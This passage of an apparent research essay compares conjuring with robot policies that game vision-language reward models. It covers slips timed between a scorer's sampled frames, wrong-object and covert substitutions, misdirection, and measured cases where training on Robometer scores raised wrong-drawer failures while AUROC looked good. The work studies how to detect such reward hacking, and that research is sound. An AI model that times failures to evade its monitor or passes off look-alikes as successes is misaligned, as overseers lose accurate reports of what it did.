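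Faure and colleagues' results don't show that eight frames are enough to judge a robot, because they only used changes in which the actions before and after each lasted at least two seconds. The clips were about seven seconds long on average, so eight frames were roughly one second apart and always caught both actions. Frames that far apart would usually miss a slip of 0.4 seconds.

The one-frame score of 40.2% is also suspicious. It is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, even though a single frame can't show a change. One model in the study did slightly better on these questions with no video at all, because some sequences of actions are familiar enough to guess.

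### Guesses from the usual course of events

A model that guesses in this way can sound as if it had watched the event. Sethuraman T V, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, introduce REVEAL, a test designed to separate two ways of getting a video wrong. Either the model never encodes the relevant information, or it encodes the information but overrides it with prior expectations.

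The test uses videos for which assuming the usual course of events leads to the wrong answer. In one set, the researchers rearranged the steps of cooking videos, so that someone might serve a dish before cooking it. In another, they asked the same questions about a black video and included an option to say that the answer wasn't there. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Video | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano |
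|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking steps in a new order | 94.9% | 69.1% | 24.5% |
| Black for ten seconds | 100% | 9.3% | 56.8% |
| One action cut out, choice of four sequences | 82% | 70% | 64% |
| Shuffled frames, mixed scenes or cuts of several seconds | 97% | 30.6% | 9.3% |

Across the cooking questions, between 56% and 70% of each model's errors were the answer that the usual order of steps would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. The black video is the clearest case, since the models had nothing to misperceive. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave an answer even though it could have declined.

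The videos with an action cut out most closely resemble a sampled rollout. When Sethuraman T V and colleagues asked for a summary of what such a video showed, Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided adding unseen content in only 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people. Given frames of a cup in the gripper, the gripper above an open drawer, and the drawer closed, a reward model might similarly infer that the robot put the cup in the drawer. That inference would be correct for most rollouts that look like this, so a model could learn to fill in unseen actions from ordinary training videos and seldom be wrong.

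The researchers also looked for the missing information inside an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained simple classifiers to tell forward from reversed video using the model's internal numbers. In the ninth layer of its language network, a classifier was right 68% of the time, but by the eighteenth layer this had fallen to 51%, where chance was 50%. So the model had some information about the direction of time and lost it before producing an answer. Classifiers for camera movement never got above 39%, where chance was 25%, so the model had little information about camera movement to begin with.

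The difference affects which part of the model an engineer would need to change. Better training or prompting of the language network could in principle recover information that the model has but overrides, while information that the video encoder never captured requires a different encoder. But Sethuraman T V and colleagues could examine the internals of only one family of open models, and the commercial models they tested are no longer current. They also had no single-frame comparison for the tests that depend on time, so they couldn't measure how much the extra frames contributed.

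A policy in training can probably exploit a reward model that fills in what it missed from the usual course of events more easily than one with poor perception. A model that misses brief events will also miss some real successes, as SOLE-R1 did when it failed to detect a latch release. Filling in the usual course of events produces errors that lean more toward success, because reward models learn largely from videos of success. Any failure that looks normal in the sampled frames may be rewarded as a completed task.

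### Something steady to learn

We can only infer whether training would teach a policy to use the gaps, based on these results and the formula for training with a penalty. Suppose a slip between two frames scores 0.7, the same as a real success, and a slip that appears in a frame scores 0.2. If a policy's slips start at random moments, 77% of them fall between frames. If the frame times are the same in every rollout, the formula predicts that training raises that share to 94% at 1/β = 3 and to 99.8% at 1/β = 10. The policy doesn't need information about the frames, because slips that appear in a frame score badly and become rarer with training.

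A policy acting between the reward model's frames needs much less precise timing than a conjurer, because the safe part of each gap lasts 1.3 seconds. The view that training finds only crude errors is therefore much weaker when the reward model receives so few frames.

The frame times have to stay steady relative to the robot's movements, which is most likely when every attempt has the same length and the arm moves at a similar speed each time. A policy that responds only to the current images can't track time, but it could still reach the drawer at about the same moment in every attempt. If the attempts vary in length, the evenly spaced frames fall at different times, and a slip that fell between frames in one attempt may appear in a frame in the next.

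If frames were sampled at random times, the policy could not learn a safe moment for the slip. Eight frames at independent random times would still miss a 0.4-second slip about 76% of the time, but that chance would be the same whenever the slip occurred. On the scores above, such a slip would earn about 0.58 on average, less than a real success. Training would still favour shorter slips, because random frames miss those more often.

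Human observers should be harder to exploit in this way, because a policy that can't see when a rater blinks or looks away gets no consistent training signal from those moments. So a trick that depends on the gaps between sampled frames is likely to work against a reward model that sees only those frames, but fail against a person who watches the whole recording.

Evidence from trained policies is inconclusive. A manual review by Schroeder and colleagues showed that GPT-5 and the Gemini models miss brief events, but it didn't show that any policy had adjusted its timing accordingly.

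A simulated experiment could test this directly. A simulated arm would carry a loosely held cup to a drawer in attempts lasting exactly 12 seconds, and a reward model would score each attempt once, at the end, from eight frames. One group of policies would train with evenly spaced frames, a second with the six inner frames shifted half a gap later, and a third with frames at random times. The simulator would record when each slip happened. If policies learn to use the gaps, slips in the first two groups should increasingly fall between their own group's frames, while slips in the third should show no such pattern. Each group would need several policies, because a single policy could settle on a moment between frames by chance.

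The researchers could then take the slips that had scored as successes and give the reward model one extra frame from the middle of each. If the score drops sharply, the trick depended on the gap between frames. If the score stays high, the reward model either failed to detect the evidence in the extra frame or detected it and still gave a high score, and sampling more frames would not have stopped the trick.

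## Getting one object taken for another

Suppose three identical cups stand on a table and a robot has to put the one covering a ball in the drawer. If the robot puts away a different cup, the last frame looks the same as if it had succeeded. An observer can detect the mistake only by following the right cup from the beginning, even when the camera records every movement. Psychologists have measured how well people do this. In early 2026 the leading vision models could hardly do it, and a few of them now do it very well.

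### How people follow identical objects

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical white crosses. Between one and five of the crosses flashed, and then all ten moved about unpredictably for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to follow the crosses that had flashed while keeping their eyes on a square in the centre of the screen. They had to press a key when one of those crosses briefly turned into a solid square, but not when any other cross did. Even with five crosses to follow, they responded correctly 85.6% of the time.

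People might manage this by attending to one target at a time, remembering where each one was, and later returning to that place to pick the nearest cross. Pylyshyn and Storm designed another experiment in which this method would work poorly. Four targets moved among four other objects at about 7.6 degrees of visual angle per second, and every object always had a neighbour within 1.5 degrees. Even with the fastest attention shifts anyone had reported, one round of checking the four targets would take about 0.14 seconds. An average object moves about one degree in that time, often far enough for the wrong object to be nearest, and a typical trial lasted about twenty rounds. On the most generous assumptions, the method should have reached about 40% accuracy. Eleven students reached 87%, so they were probably following several targets at once.

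The method that failed resembles what a program has to do when frames are widely spaced. The program has an object's old position and a new picture, and if the objects have moved further than the distance between them, the one nearest the old position may be the wrong object.

People can also follow objects that go out of sight for a moment. In Scholl and Pylyshyn's *Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion* (1999), fifteen students followed four of eight white squares for ten seconds. In one condition, the squares passed behind two horizontal bars, and each was completely hidden about two and a half times per trial, for a third of a second on average. Accuracy was about 90% when the squares stayed visible and not significantly lower when they passed behind the bars. It was clearly lower when the squares shrank to nothing and grew back on the same paths, although they were out of sight for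 just as long. People can apparently keep track of an object while it is out of sight if something seems to be covering it.

Franconeri, Pylyshyn and Scholl (2012), in *A simple proximity heuristic allows tracking of multiple objects through occlusion*, found that when an object disappears behind something and reappears, people link the two views only by how close together they are. This is a potential weakness, because a different object that comes out in the right place should pass for the one that went in.

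People can follow fewer objects when the objects move faster. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) had observers follow between one and eight of 16 identical circles and adjust the speed to the fastest they could follow for about five seconds. Each added target lowered this top speed, which fell 30% from one target to two. Observers could follow up to eight slow circles, but only one at the highest speeds.

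A spectator at a cup game has to track only one of three objects, which is relatively easy, so fast shuffling is a weak method for a conjurer. In cups-and-balls routines, the conjurer can also secretly load a ball under a cup, so that a spectator who follows every cup perfectly is still wrong about what is under it. According to *Perceptual elements in Penn & Teller's "Cups and Balls" magic trick*, Teller worked out one version with an upturned water glass and balls of paper napkin. He tipped a ball off the top of the glass into one hand while the other hand loaded a second ball underneath. *Magic and Misdirection* reports that the falling ball draws attention so strongly that the trick keeps its appeal even for viewers who know how it works.

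People can also track several targets successfully and still recall poorly which is which, as *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (Ayare and Srivastava, 2024) gives figures from that earlier work: after ten seconds, people picked out 70% of the targets but correctly labelled only 30%. In the 2024 paper's own experiment with 13 people, labelling kept pace with tracking for up to three targets but fell behind for more. If a robot had to put four identical test tubes into four labelled slots, a person watching might be sure that the right four tubes had gone in but not know whether each was in the right slot.

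### Three cups and a vision model

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 80% of the filmed cup games in the Perception Test, an older benchmark for video models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) found that many of these videos revealed the answer, because the cups were transparent or looked different enough for a model to recognise the right one in a single frame. When Liu and Lee removed those videos, Gemini's score fell to 36% on the remaining 107. On the 65 with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

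In March 2026, Liu and Lee released a stricter test, VET-Bench, with 50 computer-generated cup games and 50 card games. Each has three objects and five swaps, and lasts about 12 seconds. The objects look identical once the ball is covered or the cards are face down, so no single later frame shows where the target is. A model has to track the target's position from frame to frame. To keep this possible, Liu and Lee require that each object move less than half the smallest distance between objects from one frame to the next, so the nearest object in the next frame is always the same object. Each swap takes two seconds, so the minimum sampling rate is one frame per second.

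Every existing model tested scored close to chance. Most were nearly perfect when the cups never moved, but a single swap lowered their scores sharply. Reducing the game to two cups didn't help, although the model then only has to work out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Some models just described a shuffle and guessed. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out a plausible list of swaps, but some of them had not happened, and one wrong entry usually makes the final answer wrong.

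### Why one pass may not be enough

The order of the swaps matters. Suppose the ball is under the left cup. If the left and middle cups change places, and then the middle and right cups, the ball ends up on the right. If the same two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. A model therefore has to combine all the swaps in sequence.

These models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. A transformer could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes three rounds for 8 swaps, four for 16 and ten for about a thousand. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence of swaps would still need more rounds than the layers can perform.

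Liu and Lee turn this into a theorem about games with five or more objects. They start from the known problem of deciding whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five objects returns every object to its starting place. Computer scientists have proved that this problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Any such list can be acted out as a video, so a network that could judge every video of this kind could also solve the original problem. Earlier work shows that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in another class, TC⁰, which most theorists believe is smaller than NC¹. If they are right, no such transformer can handle games of every length in one pass, however much training it gets. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this limit because each new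 word gives the network another pass.

The theorem does not explain the scores on VET-Bench, because those games have only five swaps and three objects, for which shortcuts may exist. Liu and Lee also suggest that the task is hard to *learn* from final answers alone, because the answer can't be predicted from any small part of the video. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 cup games, and after 60 passes through the data it still did no better than chance. Another model, Molmo2, could already trace objects when asked to. Liu and Lee used 300 text examples and no video to train it to write down the target's coordinates every half second before answering, and it then scored 91%.

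### From guessing to 100%

The near-chance scores were soon out of date for the best models. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 with reasoning answered every VET-Bench question correctly, along with 92.5% of the 107 real cup games. It still scored 91.3% on the real videos mirrored left to right, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on VET-Bench's cups and 96% on its cards, but only 68.2% on the real games. The version of Molmo2 that writes coordinates fell back to chance on the real games, so success on generated videos doesn't always carry over to real ones.

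In Yang and colleagues' tests, open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench, and versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before answering did no better. Reasoning is not enough if a model misreads the swaps in the video, because it then reasons about events that didn't happen.

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made the games longer in November. It also used games that show each swap as a separate picture, so the model doesn't have to follow continuous motion. The table gives accuracy, and guessing scores 33%.

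| Model | Cup videos, 5 swaps | Cup videos, 16 swaps | Picture games, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, direct answer | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| Recurrent version of Qwen3.5-4B, direct answer | 100% | 91% | 99% |

The two rows for GPT-6 Sol are the clearest evidence that written steps matter, because only the way of answering differs between them. The model did better on 50 swaps shown as pictures than on 16 shown as motion, so its remaining errors probably came more from misreading movements than from losing count. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on both kinds of long game.

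Qwen3.5-4B learned the short games perfectly without writing anything down, but this didn't extend to longer ones. In the picture games, Ye and colleagues looked for the ball's position in the model's internal numbers after each swap. For roughly every two additional swaps, the position first became readable one attention layer (a layer that draws on earlier parts of the input) further up, until no layers were left after about ten swaps.

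Their recurrent version changes what these layers store. An ordinary attention layer stores information computed from its input, so only a higher layer can build on its result. In the recurrent version, each layer stores information computed from its own output after every group of frames and can update it when the next group arrives, so the number of updates grows with the length of the video. However, new states tend to overwrite older details. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on the Perception Test, the recurrent one was 5.8 points better on adversarial actions, one of the question types about the state after an action, and 7.7 points worse at putting events in order.

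### Scorers that answer directly

None of these three papers tested a reward model, but the gap between direct answers and written reasoning matters for robots because Robometer and RoboReward turn eight frames straight into a score. They resemble the models in the direct-answer rows of the table, but get less information. Eight frames spread over a 12-second VET-Bench video are 1.7 seconds apart, so even a perfect tracker would have less than the minimum of one frame per second.

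A robot usually moves one object at a time, so eight frames may be enough to follow it in a simple scene. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, also learned to follow five swaps without writing anything down, but Ye and colleagues trained it to name the ball's position after every group of frames. Reward models don't normally get that training. Robometer's labels give the task's progress at each frame, not which cup is which, so training on them puts little pressure on a reward model to learn to track identical objects.

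One alternative is to score with a reasoning model. GPT-6 Sol wrote about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) per VET-Bench video. At that rate, scoring each of the 5,040 rollouts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs once would take about 3 million tokens. That is affordable, but scoring every step would be much less so. Yang and colleagues instead had an external program do the tracking.

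An observer doesn't need to track most objects, because it can tell them apart in any frame, as it can with cups of different colours. The danger is therefore greatest with things that come in identical sets, such as crockery, test tubes and boxed goods. But a reward model can reward the wrong object even when the last frame plainly shows which object the robot moved.

### Opening the wrong drawer

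In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, the robot had to pull the middle drawer open by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open at the start. A failed rollout counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres.

The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. In 512 test rollouts, it opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time and had a wrong-object failure 14.1% of the time. Luo and colleagues trained five policies from this one on Robometer's scores. As a control, they trained five more on a ground-truth reward, which measured how far the middle drawer had actually opened. They also trained three policies on RoboReward's scores and three with the full training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress at each step and ends the attempt when success seems likely. The table gives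 the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's full recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs. In the five control runs, the change was between −0.4 and +4.1 points. Only two of the 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five would separate the groups this completely, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Three further runs with each reward, on another machine, gave a similar result. The policies in each comparison shared a task, starting point and training method, which leaves the reward as the cause.

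The robot mostly began choosing the wrong drawer in scenes where it had already been failing in some other way. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a different starting policy and compared each test scene before and after training. Over five runs, 302 rollouts that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures. An engineer who followed the success rate would have seen an improvement that was, in a sense, real.

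With stronger optimization, wrong-object failures can rise while successes fall. In a more restricted set-up, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise, each of which made the arm move differently. After one training run on Robometer's scores, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The reweighting formula predicts this result when the penalty is weak and the failures have the highest scores.

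### Stacking the wrong cube

The stacking experiment shows more clearly what the policy was learning from. A robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or a slightly different red, stood nearby. One cube appeared higher in the camera image than the other, and the starting policy chose between them by position.

Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube from the lower position, whichever cube it was. When the near-red decoy was there, training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on ground-truth rewards eliminated them. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, the same preference favored the correct one, so wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose to 88%.

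Colour still had some effect. In a third arrangement, the target was back in the upper position, and the decoy was blue in some rollouts and near-red in others. With a blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on that cube's original position. The policy learned to choose the same position with either decoy, and wrong-object stacks again disappeared.

### On a real arm

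The researchers then ran the drawer policies, without further training, on a real Franka arm in front of a full-size cabinet. The starting policy, the Robometer policies and the control policies each made 120 attempts, in random order within each round.

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 13 | 10 |
| Trained on ground truth | 24 | 12 |
| Trained on Robometer | 21 | 29 |

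The two trained groups differ by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

All the training took place in simulation, so these trials show that the habit carries over to a real robot, but not that training on real video would produce it. There is some reason to expect it would. When Luo and colleagues used Robometer to score videos of the starting policy's real attempts, the 10 wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and the 13 successes only 0.34. With so few attempts, the exact gap means little.

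### How an accurate scorer missed it

Engineers often check a reward model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and one that scores at random gets 0.5. Robometer's score of 0.850 on the starting policy's rollouts in the drawer task looks good.

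Against wrong-object failures alone, it got 0.539, and the uncertainty range includes 0.5. The overall figure hid this because wrong-object failures made up only 72 of the 424 failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress, and Robometer ranked successes above them 91.4% of the time. The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

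(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even a much worse scorer could have looked acceptable. If every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the first term would have been zero, but the overall figure would still have been 0.76. Something like this happened in the rollouts from the other starting policy and the policies trained from it. Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes there (AUROC 0.372), and 13 of the 16 highest scores went to wrong-object failures, yet the overall figure was 0.813.

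Training also changes the mix of failures, which the check depends on. After training on Robometer's scores, wrong-object failures made up about a third of failures, up from a sixth. If the two separate figures stayed the same, the overall AUROC would fall to about 0.78 even though the scorer hadn't changed. This is a calculation from the published averages, and Luo and colleagues don't report it.

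A good average is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against. Measuring how the model ranks each kind of failure that resembles success is much more useful, and Luo and colleagues turn this measurement into a test to run before training.

### Mistaken identity without concealment

The wrong drawer is a debatable example of sleight of hand. It meets the three conditions if the one about a changed view is interpreted loosely. The observer also mistakes one object for another, as a conjurer intends in a substitution.

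On the other hand, nothing was concealed. The frames showed the middle drawer closed and the upper one open, and a person who had read the instruction would probably notice the mistake. A conjurer's audience knows which card or coin to follow but loses track of it. Robometer seems never to have linked the words "middle drawer" to a particular drawer, since it gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle drawer even when the instruction named the upper one. The re-rendering that removed the high scores also removed the mistake from the images, rather than showing it from a better angle.

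The near-red cube is closer to a substitution trick, because some of the error could come from real confusion between two similar objects. Luo and colleagues made its colour by mixing 90% of the target's red with 10% blue, and Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot had stacked when the decoy was plainly blue. But a weaker scorer, LIV, was easy to mislead even with the blue cube, which is hard for a person to confuse with the bright red target. LIV compares only the last frame with the instruction. In one run with the restricted policy, training on its scores raised stacks of the blue cube from 18 to 53 out of 64, while correct stacks fell from 15 to 2.

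The drawer result is better described as a misread instruction than as a trick, and the near-red cube is a borderline case. Both are still relevant to sleight of hand, because a policy that has learned to take the wrong object needs only a look-alike to make a substitution.

### Predicting covert substitution

In a covert substitution, the robot would deliver a look-alike of the requested object, and the overseer's frames would not show the difference. No one has reported a trained policy that does this, so what follows is an inference from the tracking experiments and the results on wrong objects.

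A policy should not need to hide the exchange from a scorer that answers directly from a few frames. Suppose the policy starts by choosing at random among three identical cups. If the scorer can't tell them apart, the right cup and the wrong ones earn the same reward, and the reweighting formula leaves their proportions unchanged. The policy would get better at putting cups in the drawer, and its scores would approach the maximum, but it would still take the wrong cup two times in three. Wrong choices would become more common if they scored higher. This could happen because of the cups' positions, as it did with the cubes, or it might happen because a wrong cup is easier to grasp and the robot drops it less often.

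A person should catch most swaps that happen in view, since people can easily follow one slow cup among three. GPT-6.1 would probably catch them too, given enough frames. Both should be much easier to fool if the gripper covers two cups at once and the wrong one comes out where the right one should be. People tend to use position to match the cups they see afterward to the ones they saw before, and a reasoning model would have no better evidence.

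Hidden exchanges should therefore be rare in training against weak trackers, because concealment brings no extra reward. They should become more common as overseers get better at following objects in plain view, but only if the policy sometimes produces one by chance. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving each cup a label that doesn't appear in the picture. They would train some policies against a direct scorer and others against a reasoning model with dense frames, then record how often the wrong cup reached the drawer and whether the gripper had covered it on the way. If hidden exchanges were equally common in both groups, the prediction would be wrong.

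The researchers would also have to test whether the scorer gave the wrong cup a high score because it lost track of the cups or because it misread the instruction. They could render the same rollouts again with the three cups in different colours and name the right colour in the instruction. If the score for a wrong cup then dropped, the scorer had lost track of the cups. If the score stayed high, the scorer had misread the instruction, as Robometer did with drawers, and better tracking would not fix that.

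## Drawing attention away from the method

A person who keeps watching the right cup will catch a swap that happens in plain view, so magicians use misdirection to give people something else to watch or think about. Experiments on people show that this works, but also that some of the best-known elements of misdirection matter less than magicians believe. Misdirection is harder to apply to a vision model, which has no gaze to divert from the cup, but the wording of an engineer's question does affect the model's output.

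### Perception, memory and reasoning

To work out a trick, a spectator has to perceive the secret action, remember it and understand what it was for. Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014), in *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, sort the methods of misdirection by which of these steps they disrupt:

- The stage magician Blackstone disrupted perception by having a technician chase a duck that had escaped from a box. While the audience watched the chase, someone else took the remaining ducks out of the box.
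- A magician can distort memory while summing up a card trick, by mentioning that the spectator shuffled the cards. If the magician did the shuffling, the spectator may misremember the detail that explains the trick.
- To mislead reasoning, a magician can prepare a prediction for each number from 1 to 4, let the spectator choose a number, and take only the matching prediction out of the envelope. People miss this because they assume that a trick has one planned ending.

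The perception category in this scheme also includes methods that don't rely on attention, such as turning sideways so that the body blocks the view of a pocket. Putting a gripper in front of the lens is the same method. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish between what people attend to, when they attend, and how much attention they have to spare. Magicians make the secret move just after a joke or a climax, when the audience relaxes, or before the trick seems to have begun. They also give people a task that uses up their attention, such as counting the face cards in a deal.

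An overseer is in one respect easier to mislead than a magician's audience, because an overseer who accepts a false success sees nothing that needs explaining. The audience has just seen something impossible and wants to know how it happened. So a policy has little use for techniques that keep people from working out the method. Kuhn, Kingori and Peeters Grietens, in *Misdirection*, describe an experiment in which the queen of hearts seemed to travel from a deck to the magician's pocket. The pocket already held a duplicate, and 80% of people worked this out. In another version, the magician first pretended to steal a card from the deck and then showed an empty hand. People then struggled to find the answer, even though the empty hand had ruled out the false explanation. A policy would gain from suggesting a false explanation only if its overseer was already suspicious.

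Memory doesn't give a policy much to exploit either. Robometer works from a set of frames and keeps no memory that a policy could distort. SOLE-R1 might be an exception, because it receives its own last estimate of progress along with the recent frames. A misleading moment early in a rollout could raise that estimate, and the error could carry over into later estimates, but this is a guess based on its design. That leaves attention, which psychologists have also studied the most.

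### Where the magician looks

In the vanishing ball trick, a magician throws a ball into the air and catches it twice, then pretends to throw it again while keeping it hidden in one hand. Many people see a ball rise and disappear. *There's more to magic than meets the eye* (Kuhn and Land, 2006) tested whether the magician's gaze contributes to this illusion. Each of the 38 participants watched one of two videos that differed only in the fake throw. When the magician's head and eyes followed the imaginary ball, 68% of viewers saw it go up, compared with 32% when the magician looked at the hand holding the real ball.

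The trick misled viewers' eye movements less than their perception. On the real throws, most people glanced at the magician's face and then looked at the ball near the top of its flight. On the fake throw, their gaze mostly stayed lower, even if they later said they had seen the ball at the top of the screen.

The experiment had no neutral condition, so it doesn't establish that the upward gaze creates the illusion. Looking at the hand could instead have given the trick away by drawing attention to the ball. *No need for a social cue!* (Thomas and Didierjean, 2015) added the missing comparisons in three experiments.

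| Experiment | Magician's head and eyes | Viewers who saw the ball rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (62 students) | Followed the ball | 68% |
| 1 | Behind a black mask | 71% |
| 2 (70 students) | Followed the ball | 73% |
| 2 | Fixed on the camera | 88% |
| 3 (120 students) | Followed the ball | 70% |
| 3 | On the hand during the fake throw | 33% |
| 3 | On the hand throughout | 43% |

Neither the mask nor the fixed stare made a significant difference, but looking at the hand spoiled the trick. The magician's gaze can therefore reveal the secret but doesn't seem necessary for hiding it. The illusion probably depends more on the arm's movement and on what people know about thrown balls. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 studies, reports that people can experience the illusion without first seeing a real throw.

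This makes the trick more relevant to robot arms, which have no face. A gripper could close beside a cup, move to the drawer and open above it, making every movement of a real placement while carrying nothing. A policy trained on demonstrations may already do this whenever it misses its grasp, so reinforcement learning would not have to discover the behavior. Some raters might believe they saw the cup go in, though a cup still on the table would reveal the failure.

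The evidence on hand movements is similarly mixed. In 2011, Otero-Millan and colleagues tested the magician Apollo Robbins's suggestion that curved motion misdirects better than straight motion. According to *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, a curved and somewhat exaggerated hand movement made viewers more likely to look away from the secret action.

But drawing someone's gaze doesn't always fool them. *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* reports experiments that found no benefit from eye-catching motion in the French drop. In a different coin trick that De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe, showing the magician's face made the illusion less convincing. Whether a cue helps seems to depend on the trick, so an engineer can't assume that a robot's conspicuous movement will distract anyone.

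### Looking without noticing

People can also miss something that happens in full view. In experiments that began with Kuhn and Tatler in 2005, a magician dropped a cigarette or a lighter while viewers attended to something else. Most people missed the drop on first viewing. De Lucas and Duñabeitia report that viewers who already knew the method noticed the drop more often. Those who noticed it began moving their eyes towards the right place considerably earlier than those who missed it.

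Where viewers look is a poor guide to what they notice. In one version of the lighter trick, some people missed the fall even though they were looking at or near it. The researchers also made a copy of the video with the fall digitally removed, to check that people who reported the fall had seen it and not just inferred it. In another study, most people who detected a secret saw it in their peripheral vision, though they tended to believe they had looked straight at it.

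Covert attention, which people can direct to a place without moving their eyes there, seems to be what matters. Earlier researchers had been unable to tell from eye movements who had been fooled, so in *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic*, Barnhart, Costela and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of covert attention in microsaccades, the tiny eye movements people make while their gaze seems still.

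Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris in 1999, people counted basketball passes in a film while a person in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. Roughly half missed the gorilla, according to *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026).

Experts can also miss what they are not looking for. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, describes a 2013 experiment in which Drew and colleagues added a matchbook-sized gorilla to a chest scan that radiologists were searching for lung nodules. 83% of the radiologists failed to report the gorilla, including many who had looked directly at it. In another study, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma.

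A person rating robot videos will usually watch the cup, because the instruction mentions it. Raters are more likely to miss things the instruction doesn't mention, through inattentional blindness. For example, a rater checking for a firm grasp might not notice that the cup came from the wrong side of the table.

Raters can mistake an object for something else even when they give it their full attention. Deng showed 59 people 60 photographs each and asked whether AI had altered them, while a webcam tracked their gaze. Some photographs were unaltered. In the others, an AI tool had replaced one object, covering either 5–10% or 25–40% of the photograph, with something plausible or implausible for the scene. In one photograph, the dog became a cat in the plausible version and a toaster in the implausible one.

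People spent about 60% of their viewing time on the large replacements and 16% on the small ones. But a large region catches more glances by chance, and relative to their area, the small replacements drew more attention. Plausibility had no clear effect on how much people looked at a replacement, but those who had looked at one were more likely to accept it if it suited the scene. This result matters more for robots than the effect of size. It suggests that a rater could look straight at the wrong cup and accept it because a cup belongs there.

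A trick based on timing might exploit blinking. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a study in which people watching a magic trick tended to blink at the same time, especially around the secret actions. If events in a robot video had the same effect, many raters would miss the same moment, and a policy could learn from the resulting scores even though it can't see when raters blink. But a magician designed the events in the study, and we don't know whether an ordinary robot arm would produce anything similar.

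### How far conjuring can guide predictions

These experiments might suggest listing what magicians do and looking for the same methods in trained policies, but Lamont, Henderson and Smith gave a reason for caution in 2010. They argued that conjuring would not yield a general scientific theory, though they did not object to using tricks to study perception or memory. Lamont renewed the argument in *Problems with the mapping of magic tricks* (2015), after Rensink and Kuhn proposed inventories and taxonomies of magic tricks.

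Lamont gives the example of a trick in which a spectator names a card and the magician takes it out of a pocket. The same actions make the card travel if the magician says "your card is now in my pocket", but become a prediction if the magician claims to have predicted the choice. The magician could also have used many different methods, such as influencing the choice, stealing the card from the deck or keeping a full set of cards in the pocket. Because there is no natural boundary between one trick and the next, every list depends on what its author chose to count. For the same reason, Lamont considers the 2014 taxonomy just another way of arranging fuzzy concepts.

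False transfers support this criticism. Kuhn and colleagues classify them as reasoning effects because the audience misinterprets a movement. But *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* treats the French drop, a type of false transfer, as a perceptual effect because the fingers cover the coin as it falls.

Rensink and Kuhn (2015), in *The possibility of a science of magic*, reply that endless variety does not rule out a science. There are endlessly many sentences too, and linguists study them by finding their parts and the rules for combining them. Rensink and Kuhn accept that magicians can often achieve the same effect in different ways, with no particular reason to prefer one. But once a magician chooses a method and a context, people respond in roughly similar ways, and researchers can study those regularities. *A framework for using magic to study the mind* adds that biologists and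 chemists also began with informal groupings, and that people once doubted whether better ones were possible.

Both sides have a point, but Lamont's matters more for predicting what policies will learn. The taxonomy is useful as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't rank them by how likely training is to find them, and it may be incomplete. Magicians' sense of what makes a trick work is also unreliable. *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic* describes a survey in which 91 magicians rated eight factors behind a technique for controlling which card a spectator picks. They rated a time delay and a distraction as the most important, but experiments found that neither contributed.

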